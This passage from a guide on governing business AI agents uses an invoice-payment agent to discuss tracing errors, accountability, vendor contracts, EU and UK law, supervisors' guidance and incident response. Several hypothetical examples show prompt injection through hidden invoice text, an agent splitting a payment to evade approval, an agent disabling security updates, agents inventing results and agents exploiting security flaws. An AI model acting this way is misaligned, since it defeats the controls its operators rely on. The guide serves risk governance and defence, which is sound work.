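The company controls only its own agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the interacting agents share. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, as on a marketplace. In the third, on the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. If a supplier uses its own agent to answer the company's emails, the company can't read that agent's log or switch it off. It can still limit what its own agent does, for example by having it pass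 any dispute to a clerk after three exchanges.

### Finding the cause of a wrong payment

Suppose the company has divided the work among three agents. One reads each invoice and fills in a form, another matches the form to an order, and the last prepares the payment. A supplier delivers part of a £9,600 order and bills £6,900. The form has no field for partial deliveries, so the reading agent enters the amount and leaves out the supplier's explanation. The matching agent treats £6,900 as a misreading and replaces it with the order's £9,600. The payment agent prepares a payment of £9,600. The clerk sees on screen that the payment matches the order and releases it.

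No single step looks absurd given the information available at the time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case, in which several agents work together to approve payments and an error occurs. The organisation struggles to tell which component or design choice caused it, because each agent has a limited scope and the logs are fragmented.

To reconstruct the payment, the company needs what Darapaneni and colleagues call decision–action lineage, a record that runs from the source data to the action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents. Here it might contain:

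| Stage | What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The invoice as it arrived | A bill for £6,900, with an explanation |
| Handoff to the matching agent | The completed form | The right amount, but no explanation |
| Retrieval | The order and contract the agent opened | An order for £9,600 |
| Decision | The amount passed on, with the versions of the model and instructions | The matching agent changed the amount |
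| Approval | The exact screen the clerk saw, and the clerk's answer | "Matches order", with no mention of £6,900 |
| Action and effect | The payment and any later correspondence | An overpayment of £2,700 |

Every entry should carry the same invoice reference, or someone will have to match three logs by their timestamps. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a unified audit log for all exchanges between agents. They also warn that these logs grow large and repetitive, and that tools may act outside the part of the system the organisation monitors.

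The company can't replace these records by running the invoice again, because an agent may act differently on an identical request. IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the tool calls and the data passed between agents are better evidence than the agent's own account of its reasons.

Even a complete record shows only the order of events. To find out whether the vendor's update contributed, the company could run the same invoice 20 times on each version of the model. If the old version changes the amount once and the new one changes it nine times, the update is a likely cause. This comparison is possible only if the vendor still offers the old version. The company could test the form in the same way, by adding a field for partial deliveries and repeating the runs.

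### Who does what inside the company

PwC Singapore has divided responsibility for an agent system that drafts research and analysis for internal reports. Its case study in IMDA's framework names four parties, whose duties translate to the invoice agent fairly easily:

| Party at PwC Singapore | Responsibility | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use case owner | Confirms that the use is appropriate, answers for responsible use and ensures human oversight | Accounts payable manager |
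| Technology Risk Management Team | Helps assess the risks and advises on controls, access rights and data sources | The company's technology risk team |
| AI Factory | Designs, builds and maintains the system, monitors model changes and manages updates | The team that built the agent |
| End users and subject specialists | Check, correct and approve the output before anyone relies on it | The clerk |

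They all share responsibility for the overpayment. The builders designed a form that had no room for partial deliveries and failed to retest the agent after the model changed. The risk team should have asked whether the payment system checks payments against the invoice as well as the order. The manager decided how much time the clerk would have. The clerk released a wrong payment, but the screen left out the one figure that would have revealed the error. Investigators who looked only at the approval log might blame the clerk alone.

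The arrangement works less well for payments than for reports. PwC tells its staff to treat the agents' text as a first draft, and a specialist can spend an hour improving it before anyone uses it. A clerk has minutes at most before the payment goes out. The invoice company therefore can't safely rely on its clerk as much as PwC's design relies on the final reviewer. PwC also describes only who is responsible, not how the arrangement performed when something went wrong.

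PwC's list doesn't identify who accepts the residual risk. IMDA gives senior decision-makers the job of setting permitted uses, limits on data access and the approach to risk. The Five Eyes agencies want a written policy that defines legal accountability and risk ownership. For the invoice agent, the finance director would be a sensible choice to accept the residual risk. The accounts payable manager would be judging a risk taken partly to give them faster processing, and the risk team can advise but doesn't control the budget that would cover a loss. A signature under "AI risk" is too vague to commit anyone, so the director should sign for a specific risk, such as "overpayments of up to £10,000 that a clerk may miss".

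IMDA's allocation of responsibilities gives the cyber security team separate duties, including baseline safeguards, threat modelling and regular red-team attacks on the agent. In a small company, one person may have several of these roles. The builder can also write the instructions and run the tests, but somebody else should decide whether the results are good enough.

### Contracts for bought agents

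When the company buys an agent, some of the builders' duties move to a vendor that the finance director can't instruct. IMDA advises deployers to settle in the contract who owes what, particularly on security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. For the invoice agent, these terms matter most:

| Subject | What to ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
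| Security | A separate identity for each agent, narrowly limited keys and prompt notice of any breach | The company can cut off one agent without stopping the others |
| Logs | Records of tool calls and data access, in a form the company can export and keep | Without them, nobody can reconstruct the £9,600 payment |
| Data use | Where the vendor stores contracts and invoices, for how long, and whether it trains models on them | One customer's prices could otherwise leave the company's control |
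| Model changes | Notice of, say, 30 days, with the old version available meanwhile | The company can repeat its tests before the change takes effect |
| Liability | Who pays for which losses, and up to what amount | Many software contracts cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees |

The liability cap can matter more than the rest of the liability clause. If a company pays £24,000 a year for an agent and a fault costs it £60,000, a cap at one year's fees leaves it with at least £36,000 of the loss, even if the vendor admits the fault. A small customer may not be able to negotiate a higher cap, but it can reduce its possible losses by lowering the agent's daily payment limit, or it can buy a different product. IMDA similarly suggests an alternative product, an in-house agent or a narrower use when a vendor can't provide adequate controls.

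A contract binds only the parties to it. If the agent sends supplier A's prices to supplier B, supplier A can still pursue the company, which then has to recover what it can from the vendor.

MSD's default is to keep vendors' agents inside their own products, which can help a customer establish responsibility and avoid some disputes with vendors. If an expenses vendor's agent can act only on expense claims, the customer has one vendor to approach about a wrong claim and one main log to check. If the agent can also write to the purchasing system, each vendor can blame the other. MSD's own reasoning is that each vendor has tested its agent in its own environment, but perhaps nobody has thoroughly tested actions that cross between platforms, and the standards for connecting platforms are still immature. MSD doesn't report how many incidents the default has avoided, and the default doesn't help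 with faults inside a vendor's own product.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can't easily escape responsibility for its software by treating it as a separate party. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page on the website said the airline did not accept applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

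In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

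The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a consumer who reasonably relied on wrong information. If the invoice agent tells a supplier of ten years that the company will pay on Friday, the supplier may find it harder to show that it reasonably relied on an automated email. But the argument that failed in *Moffatt* would probably fail there too, because the company chose to let the agent write in its name.

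### Whether agency law fits

Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent agrees to something. Suppose it accepts a supplier's 8% price increase by email, although the company never authorised it to negotiate. If a human employee had done this, a court would ask whether the company had given the employee authority to agree (actual authority) or had acted in a way that led the supplier to reasonably believe it had (apparent authority). Legal scholars disagree on whether the same rules should apply to software.

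Traditionally, the law treats software as a tool. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, which cannot be agents in the legal sense. On this view, the acceptance is the company's own act. The rule is simple and protects the supplier, but it is hard to apply when the program chose words no person had considered.

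Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed the opposite in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They would apply the rules of authority to artificial agents, which they argue the law can do without first making software a legal person. A supplier who knew that the invoice agent was not authorized to negotiate could not then hold the company to the increase. But agency law also relies on duties that agents owe, such as loyalty, and on the possibility of suing them, and an AI agent has no money to pay damages.

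Many legal rules depend on what somebody meant or knew. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should instead hold AI systems, and through them the people and companies responsible, to objective standards such as reasonable care. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the Court of Appeal had to decide whether anyone had known of the mistake. It looked at the programmer's state of mind because the programs did only what the programmer had written. Nobody wrote the steps by which an AI agent accepts a price increase, so there may be no such state of mind to examine.

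Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that agency law and the economics of delegation describe the problems with AI agents well, since an agent may know things its user doesn't, use its discretion badly or serve someone else's interests. But it also argues that the usual remedies, such as incentives, supervision and penalties, may work poorly on software that acts faster than people can monitor.

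Treating the agent as a tool or as a legal agent would often lead to the same result for the price increase, because the supplier saw an email from the company's address and had no sign of any limit on the agent's authority. The two theories differ most when the supplier knew, or should have known, that the agent was exceeding its authority. Under either theory, the company can improve its position by stating in every email that only a named employee can agree to price changes, and by blocking the agent from replying to proposals without review.

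### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act allocates duties by role, mainly between providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The uses in Annex III include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

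Annex III of the EU AI Act does not list paying invoices, but it does cover the management of workers and access to self-employment. The agent could therefore become high-risk if the company also asked it to rate freelancers and decide who gets more work. The Act can also apply to a British company when people in the EU use the system's output.

From the new dates, the deployer of a high-risk system will have the duties set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must:

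- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk that the Act covers, and report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
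- tell workers before using the system in their workplace, and tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them.

Six months may be too short for the company's own purposes, since a supplier can dispute a payment later than that.

A deployer can become a provider and take on the larger set of duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists three ways: creating an agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs, putting its own brand on another provider's high-risk system, and substantially modifying such a system. Human involvement doesn't change the classification, so an agent that ranks candidates isn't low-risk just because a recruiter makes the final choice. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* explains that complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole, so dividing the work may not avoid the high-risk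 classification either. These points come from the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, which *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as influential but not strictly binding.

The July amendments also strengthened the position of a deployer that becomes a provider. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Providers of high-risk systems also need written agreements with the suppliers of their models and tools, with an exception for most free and open-source components. Breaches of these duties can now bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A company that plans to build a recruitment agent on a general product should therefore check first whether the vendor's terms rule out turning the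 product into a high-risk system.

High-risk systems already in use when the new dates arrive will mostly stay outside these rules until their design changes significantly. For agents, it may be hard to tell when that happens. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) examines the related distinction between adaptation that the provider anticipated and substantial modification. It concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. It advises providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The invoice company has already recorded most of this in its written authorisation and register.

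Some duties apply now, whatever the risk class. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although the Act has stated since July that they need not guarantee any particular level. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must also design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the amendments did not postpone this duty. If the company built the invoice agent and lets it email EU suppliers directly, the emails should say that an AI agent sent them.

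### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Separately, the organisation may need to carry out an impact assessment before processing begins.

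A supplier that is a company has no rights under Article 22, but a freelancer does. If an agent marks a freelancer's invoice as probable fraud and the company using it withholds a month's income, that could well be a significant effect. Having a clerk review the flag doesn't necessarily take the decision outside Article 22, because the EU's data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have real influence over the result. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also held that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud flag may be the decision if clerks nearly always follow it.

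The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. It allows significant automated decisions on more legal grounds, though the rules remain stricter for special category data. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rules apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so the time the clerk spends on each case matters legally as well as practically. The European Commission proposed rewording the EU's Article 22 in November 2025, so a deployer in the EU should check the current text.

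### Liability for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This should help claimants when a chain of agents makes the cause of an error hard to trace.

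The directive won't help the invoice company recover £2,700, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data, with exclusions for property and data in professional use. A purely financial loss doesn't count. The directive matters much more for an agent that controls a building's heating or deletes a family's photographs. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer.

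The Commission also withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025, so national law still governs most claims based on fault. When one business causes another a financial loss, the contract will usually matter most.

### What financial supervisors expect

Supervisors can examine the controls of banks and insurers before anyone suffers a loss. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk that take effect a year later. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and call for clear accountability and for risk management throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that they include AI agents. According to CNA's *Financial institutions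 remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), institutions are also accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide for their services, so a Singapore bank must answer to its supervisor for a faulty agent even if a vendor supplied it.

MAS doesn't regard the guidelines as complete for agents. It will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). In July, MAS and a group of financial companies had already published a white paper on safeguards that apply while an agent is running (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*). MAS also plans a common "know your agent" protocol, which would let banks check the identity and authority of a customer's agent. Its chief, Chia Der Jiun, advises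 consumers not to give agents the login details of their financial accounts until safeguards improve (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). The invoice company would do well to follow the same advice and have its agent submit payments through a limited connection.

In the US, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced guidance from 2011. It excludes generative and agentic AI models because, the OCC explains, they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

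A bank should still control the agents that the guidance excludes. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* points to the next sentence of the guidance, which says that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for excluded tools. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) notes that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but will do so when insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of law. A bank whose agent sends customers' money to the wrong accounts could therefore face criticism even though the guidance excludes agents. The agencies also plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, so more specific expectations may follow.

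## Updating the organisation's risk framework

The company now has an authorisation for the invoice agent, an entry in the agent register and a statement of the loss the finance director accepts. None of these appears in its older policies. If the access policy still covers only employees and the incident plan covers only intruders, the next team that wants an agent will have to settle the same questions again and may reach different answers.

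### What to change in each document

Most of the work consists of changing a few sentences in documents that people already use:

| Document | What it probably covers now | What to add for agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | What staff may type into a chatbot | Who may authorise an agent, and which actions no agent may take |
| Risk appetite | "Low appetite for operational losses" | The losses and actions the company will accept from an agent |
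| Risk register | One entry for "AI risk" | An entry for each specific event, with an owner and an amount |
| Model inventory | Each model and its version | Every agent that uses the model, with its tools, data and owner |
| Access policy | Employees who join, move or leave | Agents' identities, and expiry dates for their rights |
| Supplier review | A security questionnaire before purchase | A new review when the vendor changes the model, adds a tool or moves data |
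| Change management | Releases of new code | Changes to models, instructions, tools, memory and data sources |
| Incident response | Intruders, malware and lost laptops | Harm that an agent causes without an attacker, and who may stop it |

AI policies written for chatbots often require staff to check the output before using it. That check comes too late if an agent has already sent an email. The policy should count switching on an agent feature in software the company already owns as deploying an agent. Otherwise agents can multiply without central management, which IMDA calls "agent sprawl".

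The model inventory needs to be searchable by system and by model. If one model runs the invoice agent, a chatbot and a tool that sorts job applications, the company has to know about all three when the vendor retires that model.

#### Risk appetite

A risk appetite statement describes how much risk an organisation will take to meet its goals. "Low" gives little guidance, because a project team can describe almost any agent as low-risk. The company could be more specific:

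| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "The company has a low appetite for operational losses from AI." | "The company accepts overpayments by the invoice agent of up to £10,000 each and £25,000 a quarter. It accepts no payment to a bank account that is not already on file. If overpayments reach £15,000 in a quarter, the accounts payable manager tells the finance director. At £25,000, the agent stops preparing payments until the finance director decides whether to restart it." |

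The company can set a limit of zero payments to unknown bank accounts because the payment system blocks them, but it couldn't sensibly promise zero misread invoices, since no software enforces that.

In November 2026 the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the US, told its examiners that banks don't need a separate risk appetite for AI. Its framework uses the term "super intelligence", as some US government documents now do, for the technologies previously called AI. The OCC says examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it mostly adds to or changes existing ones, such as operational and credit risk. A board may still choose to set a risk appetite for AI, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

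The OCC's approach also suits the invoice company. If the company overpays a supplier by £5,000, it is short by the same amount whether a clerk or an agent made the mistake, so any difference between the clerk's limit and the agent's needs a reason.

#### Risk register

An organisation cannot usefully compare a risk register entry that reads "AI risk: high" with the risk of a warehouse flood. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft NIST publication, explains how organisations can use registers of technology risks to inform their overall risk profile. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) adds that organisations should describe these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can weigh them against other risks.

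If the company expects its clerks to miss 20 overpayments a year, averaging £400 each, the expected annual loss is £8,000. A flood with a 2% chance each year of costing £200,000 has an expected annual loss of £4,000. The overpayments cost more on average, but the flood could close the business for a month, so the register should also record the worst plausible loss. Until the company has tested the agent, any loss figure for it is only a guess, so a range would be more honest than a single number.

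Overpayments by an agent belong with other operational losses, and price leaks belong with other breaches of confidentiality. If each entry also names the agent, the risk team can list all the entries for that agent when someone proposes to change it.

### Why a small change can reopen an approval

The finance director approved a particular combination of model, instructions, tools, data and human checkpoints. Changing any one of them can make the evidence for that approval out of date:

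- A new model version may treat partial deliveries differently, even if it scores better on the vendor's tests.
- A new instruction can affect decisions it doesn't mention. If someone adds "avoid unnecessary delays to suppliers", the agent may query fewer doubtful invoices.
- A new tool can complete a dangerous combination. A connection to an outside company register, for example, gives the agent another way to send data out.
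- A new data source can bring in information that nobody assessed. Staff calendars might reveal medical appointments.

IMDA warns that changing one agent in a multi-agent system can have cascading effects on the others. Suppose the builders change the date format in the form that the reading agent fills in. The payment agent could then read 3 April as 4 March and treat the invoice as overdue, even though neither its model nor its instructions changed.

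Changes outside the company can affect an agent's risks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so a tool provider could alter an agent's behaviour by rewriting a tool's description. Changes within the business can also affect the risks. If a takeover doubles the number of invoices and the clerk still has 17 hours a month to review them, the checkpoint is weaker than the one the director approved.

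#### Sorting changes by size

If every correction went back to the finance director, staff would soon stop reporting corrections. IMDA recommends clear triggers for a change review and categories for the changes. The company could use these:

| Size | Examples | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Correct the spelling in an email template | The owner records the change and runs a short set of standard tests |
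| Medium | Install a new model version, reword a matching rule, or add a source of data the agent already handles | The builders repeat the full tests, including attacks, and the risk team reviews the results |
| Large | Add a tool that sends, pays or changes records; add a new kind of personal data; raise a limit; remove a checkpoint | The company repeats the risk assessment, and the finance director decides again |
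| Restriction | Remove a tool or lower a limit | The change takes effect at once, and tests follow |

The number of words edited is a poor guide to the size of a change. Changing "must" to "may" in "the agent must match an order before it prepares a payment" alters one word but could remove the matching step. That edit matters less here because the payment tool rejects any request without a matched order. A company that enforces more limits this way can therefore treat more edits to the instructions as medium or small.

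The company shouldn't wait for a committee before restricting the agent, but restrictions can still cause errors. For example, if the company removes the contract tool, the agent might start to prepare payments from the order alone. The company should pause affected invoices until the tests are complete.

After ten small edits that each passed a short test, the instructions may differ a good deal from the approved ones, so the company could require the full tests after every tenth small edit or every six months.

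The change policy would then read:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "The IT department must approve changes to application code before release." | "An agent's owner must report any planned change to its model, instructions, tools, permissions, memory, data sources or human checkpoints before the change takes effect. The technology risk team decides the size of the change. If a vendor changes the model without notice, the agent prepares no payments until it passes the full tests." |

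The risk team decides how large a change is because the agent's owner has an interest in calling it small. The OCC suggests in its framework that banks reassess a use of AI after a material change. Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may also revisit its privacy review when the model, provider, data or purpose changes, so a new model version might need the privacy team's attention as well as new tests.

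If the full tests take two people three days and the vendor releases a new version every month, the company spends 72 person-days a year on testing. It could skip some versions, but the vendor will eventually withdraw the one it is using. Automating the tests that check payments and database records would save most of the effort, and people could then concentrate on the tests involving emails and attacks.

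The Five Eyes agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that an organisation can return to one that behaved well. But restoring old instructions doesn't remove a false item from the agent's memory, so the organisation needs to restore or clear the memory too.

### What the published frameworks ask for

An organisation revising its risk framework can borrow from several published ones. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is the broadest and covers all kinds of AI. UC Berkeley's 2026 profile applies the same structure to agents. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI.

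On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to its 2023 framework, for public comment. The diagram accompanying the announcement has the same four functions as the 2023 version. A company that already uses those functions has no reason to rewrite its policy around the draft yet.

| Framework | Status | What it asks for | Where it is most useful |
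|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore framework | Voluntary; version 1.5, May 2026 | Assess and limit risks first, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and processes, and enable users to act responsibly | Planning an agent from first proposal to daily use |
| Five Eyes guidance | Advice; May 2026 | Manage privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural and accountability risks | Finding security risks and choosing controls |
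| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Voluntary; January 2023 | Govern, map, measure and manage risks | One structure for all of an organisation's AI |
| NIST SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | Draft; December 2026 | The same four functions | Preparing for the next version |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standard; 2023 | A management system for AI, with risk assessments, audits and continual improvement | Certification by an outside auditor |
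| UC Berkeley's profile for agents | Voluntary; 2026 | NIST's four functions, applied to agents | Adding agents to a process that already follows NIST |

The frameworks serve different purposes, so a company can combine them. For example, the invoice company could organise its work under NIST's four functions and use the Five Eyes categories to look for missing risks. IMDA treats its four dimensions as a cycle, so an organisation that finds a fault in daily use returns to the risk assessment.

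An ISO certificate concerns how a vendor manages AI in general, so it does not show that a particular agent works reliably. A vendor with regular audits and a well-written policy may still sell an agent that confuses credit notes with invoices.

#### The Five Eyes risk categories

The Five Eyes agencies divide the security risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs or someone steals its identity.
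- Design and configuration risks come from decisions before launch, such as checking permissions only when the agent starts.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. The agencies' example is an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. The Australian Signals Directorate later connected the gym booking incident to this category.
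- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside systems.
- Accountability risks arise when an organisation can't establish what caused an action or who should answer for it.

Structural risks are probably the hardest to fit into an ordinary risk register, where each risk is assigned one cause and one owner. In the agencies' hypothetical example, a small flaw in how several agents coordinate makes them replan repeatedly and hand each other vague tasks. The extra traffic strains the system and parts of it fail. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent selects a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions compromise another agent and expose sensitive data. Fixing any one of these faults might have prevented the worst of the damage, but no single fault explains all of it.

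The categories overlap, since a single fraudulent payment might involve excessive access, a poor setting and an incomplete log. This makes the categories more useful as a checklist for finding gaps than as a way to sort risks. If the company's register has a dozen entries about access and none about connections between agents, the risk team can see that it needs to discuss those connections next.

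### Existing security frameworks or separate rules

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security frameworks. AI systems run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. These frameworks already include least privilege, monitoring and incident response, and organisations know how to use them.

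Some of NIST's work follows the same approach. Its preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. A note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, describes a related series of "overlays" that adapt NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

The Five Eyes guidance says governance designed for people does "not always translate effectively" to agents. NIST keeps its AI risk framework separate from its security frameworks. Singapore wrote a framework specifically for agents, although IMDA says the existing principles of transparency, accountability and fairness still apply and need translating into practice.

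US banks show what can happen between the two approaches. In April, regulators excluded agents from their new guidance on model risk. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that they were right to remove rules that didn't fit language models but wrong not to replace them, since examiners would still ask banks how they test and monitor agents. The OCC's November framework fills part of that gap with sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit. These are points for examiners to consider, and Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

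The disagreement depends on how much harm an ordinary security framework would miss. Security teams mainly protect systems and data from misuse. An invoice agent that queries foreign suppliers more often than others may use only its permitted access, so it would not trigger a security alert. A clerk who has too little time to read the contracts would not trigger one either.

Even some security problems need a different kind of analysis. The Five Eyes agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. Analysts map who or what controls each part of a system, then look for control actions that would be unsafe in particular circumstances. In the £2,700 overpayment described earlier, the unsafe action was releasing a payment when the clerk's screen didn't show the amount on the invoice. The payment system and the screen both worked as designed, so checking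 each component separately might have found nothing wrong.

Extending the existing framework seems a better starting point than creating a separate process, in which an AI committee could approve an agent whose access the security team would have refused. But the company also has to make someone responsible for the problems that security teams don't normally handle. For example, the security team could remain responsible for access and logs, while the accounts payable manager is responsible for the accuracy of payments and the fair treatment of suppliers.

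### Incident response when there may be no attacker

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI systems do not act as intended or authorised. The practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

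A deployer can use its definitions straight away. A "control incident" occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as one example. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. Actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction.

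For the invoice agent, the distinction might work like this:

| What happened | How to classify it |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice led the agent to prepare a false payment | Cybersecurity incident |
| The agent split a £12,000 payment in two to avoid the manager's approval, and nobody had told it to | Control incident |
| The agent misread £1,200 as £7,200 | Ordinary error, unless it also compromised a control |

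An incident plan that begins with "identify the attacker" would fit only the first case. But the company may not know for days which case it is dealing with, because hidden text is easy to overlook. The same person should therefore have the authority to stop the agent in all three cases, before the company has classified the incident.

#### What a deployer can use

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a policy for responding to defined scenarios, enforced automatically by software. For example, the invoice company could have its payment system withdraw the agent's right to prepare payments and alert a person if the agent asks to pay an unknown account three times in an hour. The agencies also advise organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit incorrect settings and security flaws. A forgotten permission is therefore more dangerous with an agent than with an employee who never explores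 the system.

The plan should also cover near misses. The agencies define a near miss as an occurrence that caused no control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly want organisations to prioritise reviewing cases where an automatic limit or a human reviewer stopped an agent. If the database blocks the agent's attempt to change a bank account, the limit has worked, but the company still needs to know why the agent tried.

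Organisations also need a way for outsiders to report problems. A supplier who receives a competitor's prices would probably write to the invoice mailbox, which the agent reads. The company should publish a different address or telephone number that reaches a person, and test that somebody answers.

Drills can reveal gaps like this before a real incident does. The company could simulate a supplier reporting leaked prices at four o'clock on the last working day of the month, with 300 invoices waiting. Staff would have to find someone who can cancel the agent's key, work out which other suppliers received the prices, and process the urgent invoices by hand. They might also discover that shutting down the agent erases its context, which may be the best evidence of what it had read, so the company needs to save that information as the agent works.

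The October practices call for the organisation to verify and strengthen its containment before the agent resumes. Restarting the invoice agent with a new key would not be enough if the email that caused the leak were still in the mailbox.

Some of the practices are barely relevant to the invoice company. For example, the agencies tell organisations to watch for channels through which an agent could copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. A deployer that uses a model on the vendor's servers doesn't hold the weights.

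The division of work between vendor and deployer is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting with more than 400 participants. The future work it lists includes updating NIST's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. For now, the company has to agree with its vendor who will investigate incidents and how quickly each side will hand over its logs.

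### Evidence on maturity and incidents

It is easy to read too much into surveys of "governance maturity". The invoice company could have answered yes when asked whether it had an AI policy, even though that policy covered only chatbots. Asking when it last stopped an agent in a drill would reveal more. It also matters who sponsored the survey, because consultancies and IT services firms often sell help with the shortcomings their surveys find.

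In Russo and Choi's review, discussed in the first section, only eight of the 26 organisations with agents reported assessments that went beyond the model, though this is only a rough indication. The Infosys and HfS survey is less useful here because it describes how companies use agents rather than how well they govern them.

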